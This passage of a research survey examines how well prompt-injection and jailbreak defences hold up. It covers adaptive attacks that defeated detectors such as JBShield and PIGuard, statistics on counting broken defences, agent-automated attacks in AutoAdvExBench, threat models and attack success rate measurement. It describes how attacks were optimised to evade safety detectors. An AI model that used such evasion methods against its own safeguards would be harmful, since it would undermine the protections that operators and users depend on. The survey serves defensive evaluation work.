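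To isolate adaptation, Zhan and colleagues compared text optimised against the undefended agent with text optimised against the defence:

| Defence | Agent | ASR, optimised without the defence | ASR, optimised against the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting text that looks like gibberish | Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
| Rejecting text that looks like gibberish | Llama3-8B | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing outside text before the agent reads it | Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
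| Paraphrasing outside text before the agent reads it | Llama3-8B | 8% | 54% |

Much of the damage here comes from adapting the attacks to the defences. These two defences probably show that effect more clearly than most would, because their inventors designed them specifically to stop optimised text. Zhan and colleagues didn't test combinations of defences or measure how much each one interfered with normal use. Two of their eight defences, prompt sandwiching and Protect AI's detector, are also among the twelve that Nasr and colleagues broke, so the two studies together don't show twenty separate failures.

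*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) retested seven of the same twelve defences, this time on small models. It ran several static and six adaptive attacks against each defence and recorded the highest attack success rate for each type of attack. With Qwen3-4B as the agent, the average of these rates across the seven defences rose from 21.7% under static attacks to 41.8% under adaptive ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, it rose by 11.5 percentage points, from about 12% to 24%.

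He and colleagues ran the static attacks on 420 cases. Adaptive attacks were too expensive to run on that many, so they used 40 cases chosen because the undefended model was already vulnerable to them. Some of the increase may therefore come from easier cases. The undefended Qwen model's highest attack success rate also rose, from 46.2% to 57.5%, although there was no defence to adapt to.

Results also varied widely around the average. On Qwen3-4B, PIGuard rose from under 6% to 50%, while Prompt Sandwiching rose only from 25.5% to 27.5%. As in the study by Nasr and colleagues, PIGuard and MELON did well under static attacks and much worse under adaptive ones.

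The highest attack success rate (ASR) against MetaSecAlign was 25% in this study, compared with the 96% that Nasr and colleagues found. This study used much smaller agents and gave the search attack 200 queries instead of 800. A small model may also fail to complete an attacker's task even when it follows the attacker's instructions, which lowers the ASR without making the model any safer in principle.

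He and colleagues were proposing their own defence, RETA, so poor results for existing defences helped their case. RETA trains an agent to check that each action follows from the user's request. Its highest ASR under the six adaptive attacks was 7.5%, or three of the 40 cases. Under those attacks, the Qwen agent completed 56% of its users' tasks with RETA and 69% with MetaSecAlign. Outside researchers still need to check RETA's low ASR with the kind of test that the older defences failed.

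### JBShield and its replacement

A defence that withstands its developers' own adaptive attack is not guaranteed to be robust. JBShield looks for two signals in a model's internal activity, one associated with harmful content and one with jailbreaking, and flags a prompt only if both are strong enough. The JBShield paper reported an attack success rate of 0% under an attack adapted to the defence. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026), JBShield's developers did not describe the attack's objective in detail or release its code.

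Derya and Sunar attacked JBShield on Llama-3-8B by optimising text to append to harmful requests. They first optimised the text only to suppress the model's tendency to refuse, and JBShield caught nearly every attack. JBShield's detector flags a prompt only when it finds both a harmful-content signal and a jailbreak signal, so they then also optimised the text to weaken the harmful-content signal, without targeting the jailbreak signal. Across five set-ups, the attack success rate against the detector was between 40.6% and 53.4%. JBShield also has a component that changes the model's internal activity to steer it back towards refusal, and with that component the highest success rate was 30.7%.

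Those percentages leave out requests for which the optimiser produced no candidate text. The final attack's 53.4% means 47 successes among 88 candidates, from 100 requests. A simpler attack that only weakened the harmful-content signal had an attack success rate of 50%, or 47 successes among 94 candidates. Counted over all 100 requests, both attacks succeeded against the detector 47% of the time, so the original 0% was badly wrong.

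Derya and Sunar then proposed a replacement called RTV, which checks three layers of the model together, whereas JBShield checks only one layer for each signal. They attacked RTV with full knowledge of its design, and their best attack had an ASR of 7% and required 13 times as much computation. But both of their adaptive attacks optimised strings of word fragments. RTV missed 42% of the prompts from PAIR, an existing method in which a language model writes natural-sounding jailbreaks, even though PAIR had never been adapted to RTV. The 42% is not an ASR, because the model might have refused some of those requests anyway, but it suggests that an attacker who adapted PAIR to RTV could do better than 7%.

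### Evidence that some defences hold

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) reports the most striking favourable result. It tested ways to keep a chatbot's secrets by putting three secret codes in the system prompt and having an automated attacker try to extract them. The paper calls this prompt injection, although the attacker is the user. The attacker sent ten prompts per round and used the results to write the next ten.

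Five defences that worked on their own, such as telling the model never to reveal credentials or screening the user's input, failed between rounds 39 and 277. The one that lasted longest put security rules at both the start and the end of the prompt, and a 25-round test would have found only a tiny leak. The exception was an output filter, ordinary software that blocks any response containing text from the system prompt. Nothing leaked in three runs of 5,000 attacks each.

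The finding of zero leaks in 15,000 attempts is less surprising than it looks, because the filter and the scoring program both searched for exact text. If the chatbot had spelled out a code letter by letter or encoded it differently, the filter could have let it through and the scoring program would have missed the leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this. The attacker also learned from the scores, and every attempt against the filter scored zero, so it had no partial successes to build on. Most of the authors work at Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems, and their paper recommends the company's product.

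The result is still useful within its limits, because the filter's decision doesn't depend on what the attacker has persuaded the model to do. The filter works because the operator knows in advance the exact strings that must not appear. Nobody has such a list for harmful advice, and you can't tell whether the user or a stranger wanted an agent to send an email by searching for forbidden text.

Deep and colleagues also tested a combination of every defence except the output filter. Of 5,000 attacks, 23 caused leaks, but the worst scored 0.10 on a scale where leaking a single secret code scores 0.30, so by that measure no code got out. This is some evidence for layering defences, even ones that fail individually. Nasr and colleagues are more pessimistic, and report that their attacks still worked against several filters combined.

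Other defences use ordinary software with fixed rules, outside the model, to control what an agent may do. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of these systems, including CaMeL, FIDES and Progent. The creators of several of them report that almost no attacks succeeded on the AgentDojo benchmark.

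CaMeL has the agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted material. If a user asks for a summary of an email, the plan is to read the email and summarise it, and hidden instructions in the email cannot add a step that sends files to a stranger. Nasr and colleagues left defences like this out of their retest because their attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Five of the fourteen authors had also co-written the CaMeL paper. The design also limits the agent, which cannot plan ahead if the user says "do whatever Anna's email asks", because the right actions depend on the email. Nasr and colleagues suggest testing these defences on such tasks, where untrusted text has some legitimate influence over what the agent does next.

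## What the counts of broken defences can show

Nasr and colleagues broke all 12 of the language model defences they tested, and Tramèr and colleagues broke all 13 of theirs, nearly all for images. How the researchers chose these defences mostly determines whether we can conclude that almost every published defence would fail a proper retest.

### If the twelve were a random sample

Suppose a share *p* of the defences in a large literature would fail a competent retest. If a researcher picks 12 at random and retests them, the chance that all 12 fail is *p*<sup>12</sup>. If *p* is 90%, that chance is 28%, so 12 failures out of 12 would not be very surprising. If *p* is 50%, the chance is 1 in 4,096.

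The 95% lower bound is the value of *p* at which the result would be a one-in-twenty event:

*p*<sup>12</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05<sup>1/12</sup> ≈ 0.78

The researcher could then say with 95% confidence that at least 78% of the defences in the literature would fail. The bound is one-sided because 12 failures out of 12 are consistent with a failure rate of 100%. For *n* failures out of *n*, the bound is 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, which rises slowly with *n*. Thirteen out of 13 gives a bound of 79%, and it takes 59 out of 59 to raise the bound to 95%.

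### The attackers chose the defences

The 78% bound doesn't apply to the actual twelve defences, because nobody drew them at random. Nasr and colleagues picked well-known defences covering a wide range of techniques, and left out designs like CaMeL, which they expected to withstand most of their attacks. Tramèr and colleagues also considered how defences would fail when choosing which to include. They wanted each one to illustrate a different idea, so if they believed that two "would fail in identical situations", they kept only one.

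The way defences are chosen for testing can greatly affect how many are broken. Suppose half of the defences in a large literature are sound, and an experienced attacker picks 12 that look weak. If each guess has a 95% chance of being right, there is a 54% chance that all 12 will fail. If the 12 were picked at random, the chance would be one in 4,096.

Breaking several similar defences also provides less evidence than breaking the same number of unrelated ones. The 12 that Nasr and colleagues broke belong to four families. If defences in the same family always had the same outcome, the 12 results would amount to four observations, and the lower bound would drop to 47% even with random selection.

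Selection can also make the literature look better than it is. Well-known defences and those accepted by leading conferences have had more scrutiny than the average preprint, so obscure ones may fail more often. A retester could raise or lower the count considerably by changing the mix of defence types. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection defences, finds that system-level defences, which control an agent from outside the model, are the most robust. It also notes that the eight defences that Zhan and colleagues retested were mostly the simpler kind, based on prompts and filters.

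Two of the older retests avoid much of this problem because they chose what to test by a rule. Carlini and Wagner took every detector from the first papers to propose any, and Athalye and colleagues took every defence at one conference that made a particular kind of claim. The failure rate for such claims at that conference was therefore seven out of nine, with no sampling error. That figure is much weaker evidence about other defences. Even if the nine had been a random sample of all defences, the 95% lower bound on the share that fail would be only 45%.

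Nasr and colleagues broke 12 out of 12 defences, and they present this as evidence that the usual tests of language model defences are misleading, not as an estimate of a failure rate. The result supports that claim well, and it gives readers good reason to distrust the next near-zero attack success rate that comes from the same kind of test.

### Retests that nobody publishes

Tramèr and colleagues published the result for every defence on their initial list, so they did not drop the ones that held. Few other retests offer that assurance. Suppose researchers retest 100 defences and break 60. If they publish 90% of the successful attacks and 10% of the unsuccessful ones, the literature will contain 54 breaks and four survivals. A reader who counts them will find that 93% of the defences were broken, when the rate across all 100 was 60%.

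Nobody knows how often successful and failed attacks are published. Carlini and colleagues note in *AutoAdvExBench* that academics don't usually regard breaking a single defence as a research contribution, so published attack papers tend to break eight, nine, ten or thirteen at once. This keeps some successes out of the literature as well as failures, because a team that breaks two defences and fails on six has little to submit.

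Defence papers, too, leave out unsuccessful attacks. *APEX* (2026), which proposes a defence for language model agents, tried AutoDojo's adaptive attack on one combination of benchmark and model. The attack succeeded little more often than the benchmark's original attacks, and the paper excludes it from the reported stress tests on the grounds that it added little pressure. An appendix discloses this and warns that the observation may not carry over to other attacks and models. But an attack can fail because the defence is strong or because the attack is weak, and someone counting attempts would want to see it in either case.

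### What counts as broken

Studies define a broken defence differently, so adding up their counts mixes different verdicts. Tramèr and colleagues measured each defence against its original claim rather than trying to reduce its accuracy to 0%, and they say some of the techniques may still have merit. Nasr and colleagues describe the twelve defences they attacked as broken "either fully or substantially". *AutoAdvExBench* sets the threshold for a break at half of normal accuracy, regardless of the original claim.

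A defence can count as broken under one of these definitions but not another. Suppose a classifier gets 90% of ordinary images right and its authors claim 80% accuracy under attack, but a retest finds 50%. That is far below the claim, but it is more than half of 90%, so *AutoAdvExBench* would not count the defence as broken. Conversely, one of the two surviving defences from 2018 met its claim of only 16% accuracy under attack, which is far below half of any useful classifier's normal accuracy.

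A count of broken defences can measure how often authors were wrong or how often defences are weak. The first is useful to someone studying the field's research practice, but an operator choosing a defence mostly needs to know how weak it is.

### Most defences never get a retest

To retest a defence, researchers need a version they can run. Every defence Tramèr and colleagues chose had code that was public or available on request. Rebuilding a defence from its paper takes longer than running existing code, and the authors can always reply that the copy was faulty.

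Breaking defences also depends on a few volunteers. Carlini wrote in 2024 that he had spent nearly a quarter of his life on it, although by then hundreds or perhaps thousands of people had the skills to do it.

*AutoAdvExBench* gives a rough idea of how many defences remain untested. It mentions over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work had shown to be ineffective, and its literature search found 1,652 papers that might propose a defence. Thirty is less than 2% of 1,652, but the true share is uncertain because other defences have also been broken and some of the 1,652 papers will turn out not to be about defences. If nothing is known about the untested papers, the failure rate for the whole set could be anywhere from about 2% to nearly 100%. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about how the untested papers resemble the tested ones.

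### AutoAdvExBench as a traceable sample

Carlini and colleagues built *AutoAdvExBench* to test AI agents, not to estimate a failure rate. Even so, it is closer to a proper sample of image defences than the retests of hand-picked defences, because the researchers recorded how they narrowed the whole literature down to the defences they attacked.

| Step | What remained |
|---|---|
| Collect almost all papers uploaded to arXiv in ten years | 612,495 papers |
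| Use a simple text classifier to find work on adversarial machine learning | just over 10,000 papers |
| Ask GPT-4o which papers might propose a defence, tolerating false alarms | 1,652 papers |
| Drop papers without a code link, then check by hand for real and diverse defences | 211 papers |
| Try for a few hours to run each one | 40 repositories, covering 46 papers and 51 implementations |

There are more implementations than papers because some papers propose several defences, and because outsiders had written their own versions of others.

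The 51 are not a random sample either, but readers can at least see what is missing. Most of the 211 papers dropped out because their code needed outdated libraries or lacked instructions. Carlini and colleagues stress that this doesn't mean the papers are wrong. These exclusions probably removed more old defences than new ones. Few authors tried adaptive attacks when the older defences were published, so the sample may look stronger than the full set.

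The check for diversity probably has the opposite effect. Dozens of variants of adversarial training differ in how the developer trains the model but not in how anyone would attack it, and the team aimed to include only one or a few. Adversarial training is also the approach that has held up best. Leaving out most of its variants makes sense for counting ideas, but it makes the failure rate higher than it would be in a count of papers.

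### What the agents broke

The agents attacked the real defences and 24 simplified ones from a Google self-study course, rewritten to be easy to read and analyse. Carlini and colleagues published the newest scores in July 2025, in the final version of the study. The scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet below come from the first version.

| Agent | Simplified exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
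| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Skill at the exercises was a poor guide to skill with real code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did almost as well as Opus 4 on the exercises but broke less than half as many real defences. (The first version of the study is inconsistent about Claude 3.5 Sonnet, giving both six and nine real defences out of 51. The 13% matches six.)

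Much of the difficulty came from the software rather than the robustness of the defences. The team split each attack into four steps and recorded how far the agents got. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences running in a form it could attack. It obtained usable gradients for 22, made a single-step attack work on 13, and made a full multi-step attack work on 11. So 20 of its 40 failures came before it had tried an attack.

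At least three of the defences that no agent broke in the first version were already known to be weak, because Tramèr and colleagues had broken them in 2020. One was the group of classifiers combined through an error-correcting code. The best agent reduced its accuracy only to 63%, whereas Tramèr and colleagues got it below 5%. Carlini and colleagues gave the agents the published attack papers, but this made no significant difference.

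The 37% is therefore better read as a rough minimum than as a failure rate. It is only rough because an agent could have exploited a flaw in the team's set-up rather than in the defence itself.

*AutoAdvExBench* solves the problem of unpublished failures. Its companion web page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists unsuccessful runs alongside successful ones, with logs. Runs in the first version cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so researchers could afford to retest every defence with working code whenever a better model came out. But the public table stops at Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and today's agents would probably break many more of the 51 defences.

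Agents are already much better at a related task, designing white-box attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), their attacks beat more than 30 existing methods on jailbreak and prompt injection benchmarks. This task is simpler than *AutoAdvExBench* because an agent can keep improving one score without first repairing someone else's old code. *Claudini* argues that a new defence should survive at least this kind of attack before anyone believes its robustness claims. If authors adopted that rule and also published the failed attacks, later counts of broken defences would depend much less on which defences retesters chose to examine.

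### Auto-ART's analysis of the field

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) presents what Talluri calls a structured meta-scientific analysis of how researchers test robustness, and a software toolkit of more than 50 attacks. Talluri, an independent researcher and the only author, examines nine sources using seven procedures, such as tracing citations and listing untested assumptions.

Nine sources are too few to support a failure rate, and Talluri doesn't calculate one. Talluri gives criteria for including a source but doesn't describe a search or report how many papers were rejected, so readers can't trace the selection as they can in *AutoAdvExBench*. The abstract describes all nine sources as peer-reviewed, but the paper's tables list one as a software toolkit with no proceedings text. The most useful count in the paper comes from a 2020 study by Croce and Hein, who retested more than 50 defended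 models with a standard set of attacks. In all but one case, they found lower robust accuracy than originally reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

Some headline figures don't match the detailed results. Talluri, citing *AutoAdvExBench*, reports that agents do four to six times better on simplified exercises than on real defences. That fits Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 75% on the exercises and 13% on the real defences, but the ratio is about 2.6 for both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.

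Talluri also tested ten CIFAR-10 models against several kinds of limit on the attacker, including limits on the combined size of all the changes to an image. The abstract reports a 23.5-percentage-point gap between average and worst-case robustness, but in the results section that figure is the drop from the usual single-limit score to the worst case. The average across limits was 12.3 points below the usual score, so the gap between average and worst case is 11.2 points.

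The toolkit's detector for gradient masking reportedly catches 92% of cases, or 11 out of 12. Talluri chose the detector's threshold to reach at least 92% on those same 12 cases, so the figure measures how well the threshold fits them, not how well it would work on others. Even 11 out of 12 on new, randomly chosen cases would give a 95% lower confidence bound of only 66% on the detection rate. Talluri acknowledges that the thresholds may need recalibrating for other data and models, and that every model tested was a CIFAR-10 classifier.

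A more basic problem with the detector's formula is that its main signal treats a large average gradient size as a sign of masking. A defence that rounds its input, like the staircase described earlier, has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so it would get the best possible score. The toolkit has two other warning signals and raises an alarm when at least two of the three go off. One measures how much the gradient changes when someone adds a little noise to the input, and on a flat stair it hardly changes. The other compares white-box with black-box attacks and might well go off, but one signal isn't enough to raise the alarm.

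## How threat models decide what can be measured

Limiting an attacker to changing each colour value by at most 8/255 lets researchers score attacks automatically. A person labels the original photograph once, and researchers apply that label to every image within the limit, assuming that such small changes can't alter what the picture shows. A program can then test thousands of altered images and count the errors without a person labelling each one, which would be necessary for larger changes.

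Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found essentially the same rule in well over fifty defence papers. They think it spread partly because it was easy to score. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote both this critique and the panda paper, had originally meant small pixel changes as a toy problem, in the hope that a solution would carry over to harder problems.

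### Few real attackers face the pixel limit

Many defence papers claimed to improve security, so Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make changes too small for anyone to notice. They sorted attackers by the inputs they can supply, and found plausible examples of every kind except attackers limited to unnoticeable changes.

| What the attacker may supply | Example |
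|---|---|
| A given input with unnoticeable changes | None found |
| A given input with any changes that keep its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped or re-filmed to evade copyright detection |
| Any input that doesn't look suspicious | A disguise that fools face recognition while guards are watching |
| Any input that delivers a certain payload | Spam or malware |
| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

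The usual example in defence papers was an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

Some attackers don't need to change the input. If a classifier gets 10% of ordinary images wrong, anyone who keeps submitting ordinary images will soon find an error. Many defences lower accuracy on ordinary images, which makes such errors easier to find.

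Gilmer and colleagues also tested the adversarially trained MNIST classifier by Madry and colleagues, which nobody had broken within its stated limit. That limit allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Gilmer and colleagues instead changed only background pixels, by any amount, so that a person could still read the digit. This attack reduced accuracy to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also caused errors, after a median of six queries.

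The limit is a poor measure of visibility too. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to notice but usually counts as a large change. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) proposed a wider threat model that covers every change people can't perceive, though it leaves out visible patches. Using such a threat model requires a measure of how similar two pictures look to a person. Some of the best measures available to Gilmer and colleagues were neural networks, the same kind of system whose robustness was in question.

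### The limit as a necessary first test

Carlini and colleagues, again including Goodfellow, replied in their 2019 guide to evaluation. They accept that the pixel limit is "highly limited" as a description of real threats, but argue that a model that fails against attacks within that limit will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker.

Write Δ for the changes within the limit and Δ′ for the changes a real attacker can make. If Δ′ includes everything in Δ, then

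robust accuracy over Δ′ ≤ robust accuracy over Δ.

A classifier with 40% robust accuracy under the pixel limit therefore has at most 40% against the stronger attacker. A classifier with high robust accuracy under the pixel limit can still do poorly against the stronger attacker, as the MNIST classifier did.

The inequality only holds if the real attacker can make every change in Δ. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) note that real attackers may make larger changes than the ℓp limit allows, but that the limit also lets the attacker set every pixel exactly, which requires complete control of the input. Someone who uploads an image file has that control, but someone who puts stickers on a road sign doesn't, so a classifier could fail the pixel test and still resist the stickers.

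Mangal and colleagues nevertheless defend the limit as a minimal requirement for security-critical uses. They also acknowledge that companies deploy vulnerable models and rarely adopt certified defences, so most buyers evidently don't insist on this requirement.

Goodfellow himself argued in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) that the limit is a good way to formalise basic research but "is not the real game". The two camps therefore disagree less about the limit than about what papers using it may claim. Robustness to small changes is a well-defined scientific result, but a paper needs a further argument to claim that it makes a product safer.

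### Why language models are harder

Jailbreaks are the kind of threat that Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers to study, because real people use them to attack real products and can type whatever they like. But Rando and colleagues argued in 2025, in a paper later published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, that the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

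Jailbreak researchers have no formal definition of harm, no natural distance limit, and no clear rule for which prompts count as attacks. For example, a user who asks a model to repeat harmful text gets harmful output but learns nothing new. *TRAP* (2026), which presents a jailbreaking method, also acknowledges that the field needs a clearer shared definition of success, because many responses are incomplete or only partly compliant.

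It is hard to search for attacks automatically without a formula for harm. An attack on a classifier can maximise the error on the correct label, which is what the attacker wants. An attack on a chatbot has to maximise a substitute, such as the probability that the reply begins by agreeing to help, but the rest of the reply may be useless. Defenders also need strong searches for adversarial training. Developers of language models mostly train against known attacks and rely on new ones being similar.

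Researchers have to measure both whether a model's responses are harmful and how much a defence worsens the model for ordinary users, since a chatbot that refuses every request resists every jailbreak. For an image classifier, they can measure the loss as a drop in accuracy on a test set, but no single test covers everything people use a chatbot for. Companies also change their commercial models without notice, so two teams may not be testing the same model.

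These difficulties compound, because researchers who can't define harm can't search for it well, and when their searches are weak, a low attack success rate is weak evidence of robustness. This is good reason to think the field would struggle to recognise progress, but it gives weaker support to the paper's title, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, because defences might improve even while the measurements are poor.

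In a more extreme case, some researchers try to build models that stay safe even if an attacker fine-tunes them. This would be a silly threat model for an image classifier, since the attacker could train it to give wrong answers. But someone who wants dangerous information from a language model may not care if fine-tuning damages its other abilities.

When an attacker can change the model's weights as well as its input, an evaluator must search over both, and the weights often have around a thousand times as many dimensions as the input. The evaluator also has to choose many more settings for retraining, and a bad choice can make a weak defence look strong. Researchers have a fixed copy of the model, though, and Rando and colleagues don't list reproducibility as a problem in this setting.

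A separate position paper, *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), gave a similar diagnosis and recommended smaller problems with clearer scores. Rando and colleagues want authors to state whether they are studying a real security threat or trying to understand adversarial machine learning. A demonstration that a product gives dangerous answers can be valuable even if nobody can quantify "dangerous". They argue that scientific understanding needs narrow problems that researchers can define formally.

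### Objections to the pessimistic view

One of the objections Rando and colleagues consider is that the field has at last started working on the right problem, and that real security was always going to be messy. Researchers could invent a jailbreak equivalent of the pixel limit, such as letting the attacker add only a short passage of fixed length, but most have chosen not to. The history of the pixel limit supports both sides. The limit gave researchers something they could measure, but by 2018 the best solutions did not seem to carry over to other kinds of attack.

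Another objection is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial examples, because a chatbot only has to avoid certain answers in every context, whereas a classifier has to label guacamole as guacamole and never label a cat that way. Rando and colleagues reply that a user can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions and combine the answers. The objection is stronger for secrets like the codes that Deep and colleagues protected with a text filter.

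Companies increasingly rely on several layers of safeguards, such as separate classifiers that monitor the conversation. Rando and colleagues accept that these layers protect users, but worry that secrecy and complexity prevent outsiders from testing them properly.

Operators can't count on the contorted prompts that get through their layers of defence to make the model's answers worse, so the layers need to stop the attack. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested 28 jailbreaks on five benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while the more capable Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7%. The strongest known attack on deployed classifiers caused almost no loss.

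### Are newer models harder to attack?

The best evidence that safeguards have improved comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models with the cooperation of their developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes tests of two systems released six months apart. The institute's experts needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak, which works across many harmful requests, for the earlier system and more than seven hours for the later one. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas.

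A government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, called this a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". The comparison covers only two systems. The quicker attack used a vulnerability that was already public, while the slower attack had to be invented, so some of the difference reflects what other attackers had already published.

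In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the Institute's work, Davies (2025) said that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Davies attributes gains in robustness mainly to companies' investment in safeguards rather than to smarter models. In data from a public attack competition, general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness between models (R² = 0.097).

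Tests from 2026 also point to improvement. *JailMeter* (2026) ran 11 published attacks on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success rates were generally lower on newer models. Some small models also looked safer, but because they couldn't follow a complicated jailbreak rather than because of their safeguards. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) describes single-prompt attacks as increasingly unsuccessful, but attackers who adapt to a model's refusals as still a credible threat.

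FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI's toolkit found universal jailbreaks for two models, at a cost of about $58 and $278. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), identifies the models as Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held under the same conditions, but FAR.AI says this does not guarantee that they are secure.

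*For Research Purpose Only* (2026) presents a jailbreak that partly worked on GPT-5.6 Sol, though it was much less effective than in its first tests, on older models, in May 2026. OpenAI's filters rejected the very long prompts of two older methods before they reached the model, so those failures aren't evidence about the model's own training. The results don't contradict FAR.AI's, because the two tests used different attacks and measures of success.

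Rando and colleagues would call most of this average-case progress. Average-case robustness is how often a system withstands inputs drawn from a chosen collection, such as a set of published jailbreaks. Researchers can estimate it from a few hundred samples. Worst-case robustness depends on the most damaging input the threat model allows, which a sample is unlikely to contain. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack in general but think worst-case robustness has barely improved.

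The Institute's record supports them, since by December 2025 it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. But a worst-case test rates a system that took ten minutes to break the same as one that took seven hours. To distinguish the two, evaluators have to measure the attacker's effort and then decide how much effort a real attacker would make.

### What an attacker knows and can spend

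Carlini and colleagues, following Kerckhoffs' principle, recommend assuming a very capable attacker. Any secret the defender keeps must be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. A random number drawn afresh for every input qualifies, but the design of a filter doesn't, because the defender can't quickly replace it once it leaks. They see no justification for studying an attacker who doesn't know about the defence, since withstanding such an attacker is the bare minimum.

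Gilmer and colleagues quote an older warning that assuming an all-knowing attacker may be "overly pessimistic". A social media site might ban users the first time they upload a prohibited picture, which would rule out an attack that needs thousands of queries. Companies deploy malware classifiers that they expect a determined programmer to evade, because the classifiers still catch familiar malware from less skilled attackers.

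Goodfellow added a dissenting passage to the same paper, arguing that assuming an attacker is always present is usually as unrealistic as assuming there never is one. If a share *q* of inputs come from attackers, then

expected accuracy = (1 − *q*) × clean accuracy + *q* × robust accuracy.

Suppose an undefended classifier has 76% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, and a defence changes these to 70% and 30%. The defence loses six percentage points on ordinary inputs and gains thirty on attacked ones, so it is worth using if more than one input in six is an attack. If a retest with a stronger attack then cuts robust accuracy from 30% to 2%, most researchers would call the defence broken. For an operator whose attackers can run the stronger attack, the defence is now worth using only if more than three inputs in four are attacks. The threshold is still one in six if the attackers can run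 only the weaker attack.

Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a calculation in which a model defended with adversarial logit pairing beats an undefended one if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time and stay within the assumed threat model. The calculation used an attack with only ten steps, so a stronger attack could raise that threshold.

Limits on the number of rounds an attacker can use matter just as much for language models. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) reports a 100% success rate on all 40 models it tested, with a median of fewer than ten rounds on 31 of them. But the hardest prompt took six rounds on the easiest model and 926 on the most resistant. With a limit of 100 rounds, a researcher would have recorded that model as safe against the prompt. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether anyone would continue for 926 rounds.

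An attack can also take much less effort once someone has discovered it. If a person spends seven hours finding a universal jailbreak and then publishes it, the next attacker may need ten minutes, at least until the company fixes the weakness. An operator therefore can't assume that every attacker will need as long as the first.

The UK AI Security Institute thinks even breakable safeguards are useful if they delay misuse of the most capable models, because governments and companies can use the time to prepare. This argument depends on how long the delay lasts, which an attack's success rate under unlimited computation doesn't measure.

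## What an attack success rate measures

The imaginary attack paper's result of 65% against 40% does not by itself prove that the new jailbreak is better. Chouldechova and colleagues use ideas from statistics and social science to work out when two attack success rates (ASRs) can support such a claim.

Suppose that in a medical trial, 65% of patients on a new drug are alive after three years, compared with 40% on the standard treatment. Doctors care about these percentages because they help estimate survival among everyone who might take each drug. The survival rate in that wider population is the estimand, and the percentage in the trial is an estimate of it. Calling the new drug better also assumes that three-year survival is what matters, rather than side effects or cost.

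### The quantity behind the percentage

In a jailbreak study, the estimand is a probability. If *P* is a request and *R* is the target model's response to the attack, the attack success probability is

α = Pr[*s*(*R*, *P*) = 1], for a request *P* drawn at random from *D*

*D* is the population of requests the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. The function *s* is the true standard of success, and returns 1 only if the response really is the kind of behaviour the researcher is testing for. The researcher also has to state the conditions, such as the attacker's access and number of tries. Nobody can observe α directly, so researchers use a short list of requests in place of *D* and a fallible judge in place of *s*, and report the resulting ASR.

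Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make a comparison of ASRs meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the estimands are worth comparing. A trial that compared three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another would fail this condition, however many patients it had. The second, measurement validity, is that each ASR is a good estimate of its own estimand. An ASR can fail this condition if many of the "harmful" requests are harmless, or if the judge makes more mistakes with one method's responses than with another's. Confidence intervals only account for chance variation, so they don't solve either problem.

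Two scores from the same test may not be comparable. If a developer trains the second version of a model on a benchmark, the benchmark no longer measures what it did for the first version. Different tests can also measure the same thing. Checking a Canadian chatbot for toxic language takes different test items in English and French, but one definition of "toxic" can cover both.

### How several tries become one success

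An attack success rate is usually the share of requests for which the attack succeeded. Each request may have had hundreds of tries, and an aggregation rule turns their results into a single success or failure for that request.

| Rule | A request counts as a success if |
|---|---|
| One-shot | its only response succeeds |
| Best of *K* | at least one of *K* responses succeeds |
| All of *K* | every one of *K* responses succeeds |
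| Best single template | it succeeds with the one prompt template that did best over the whole list |

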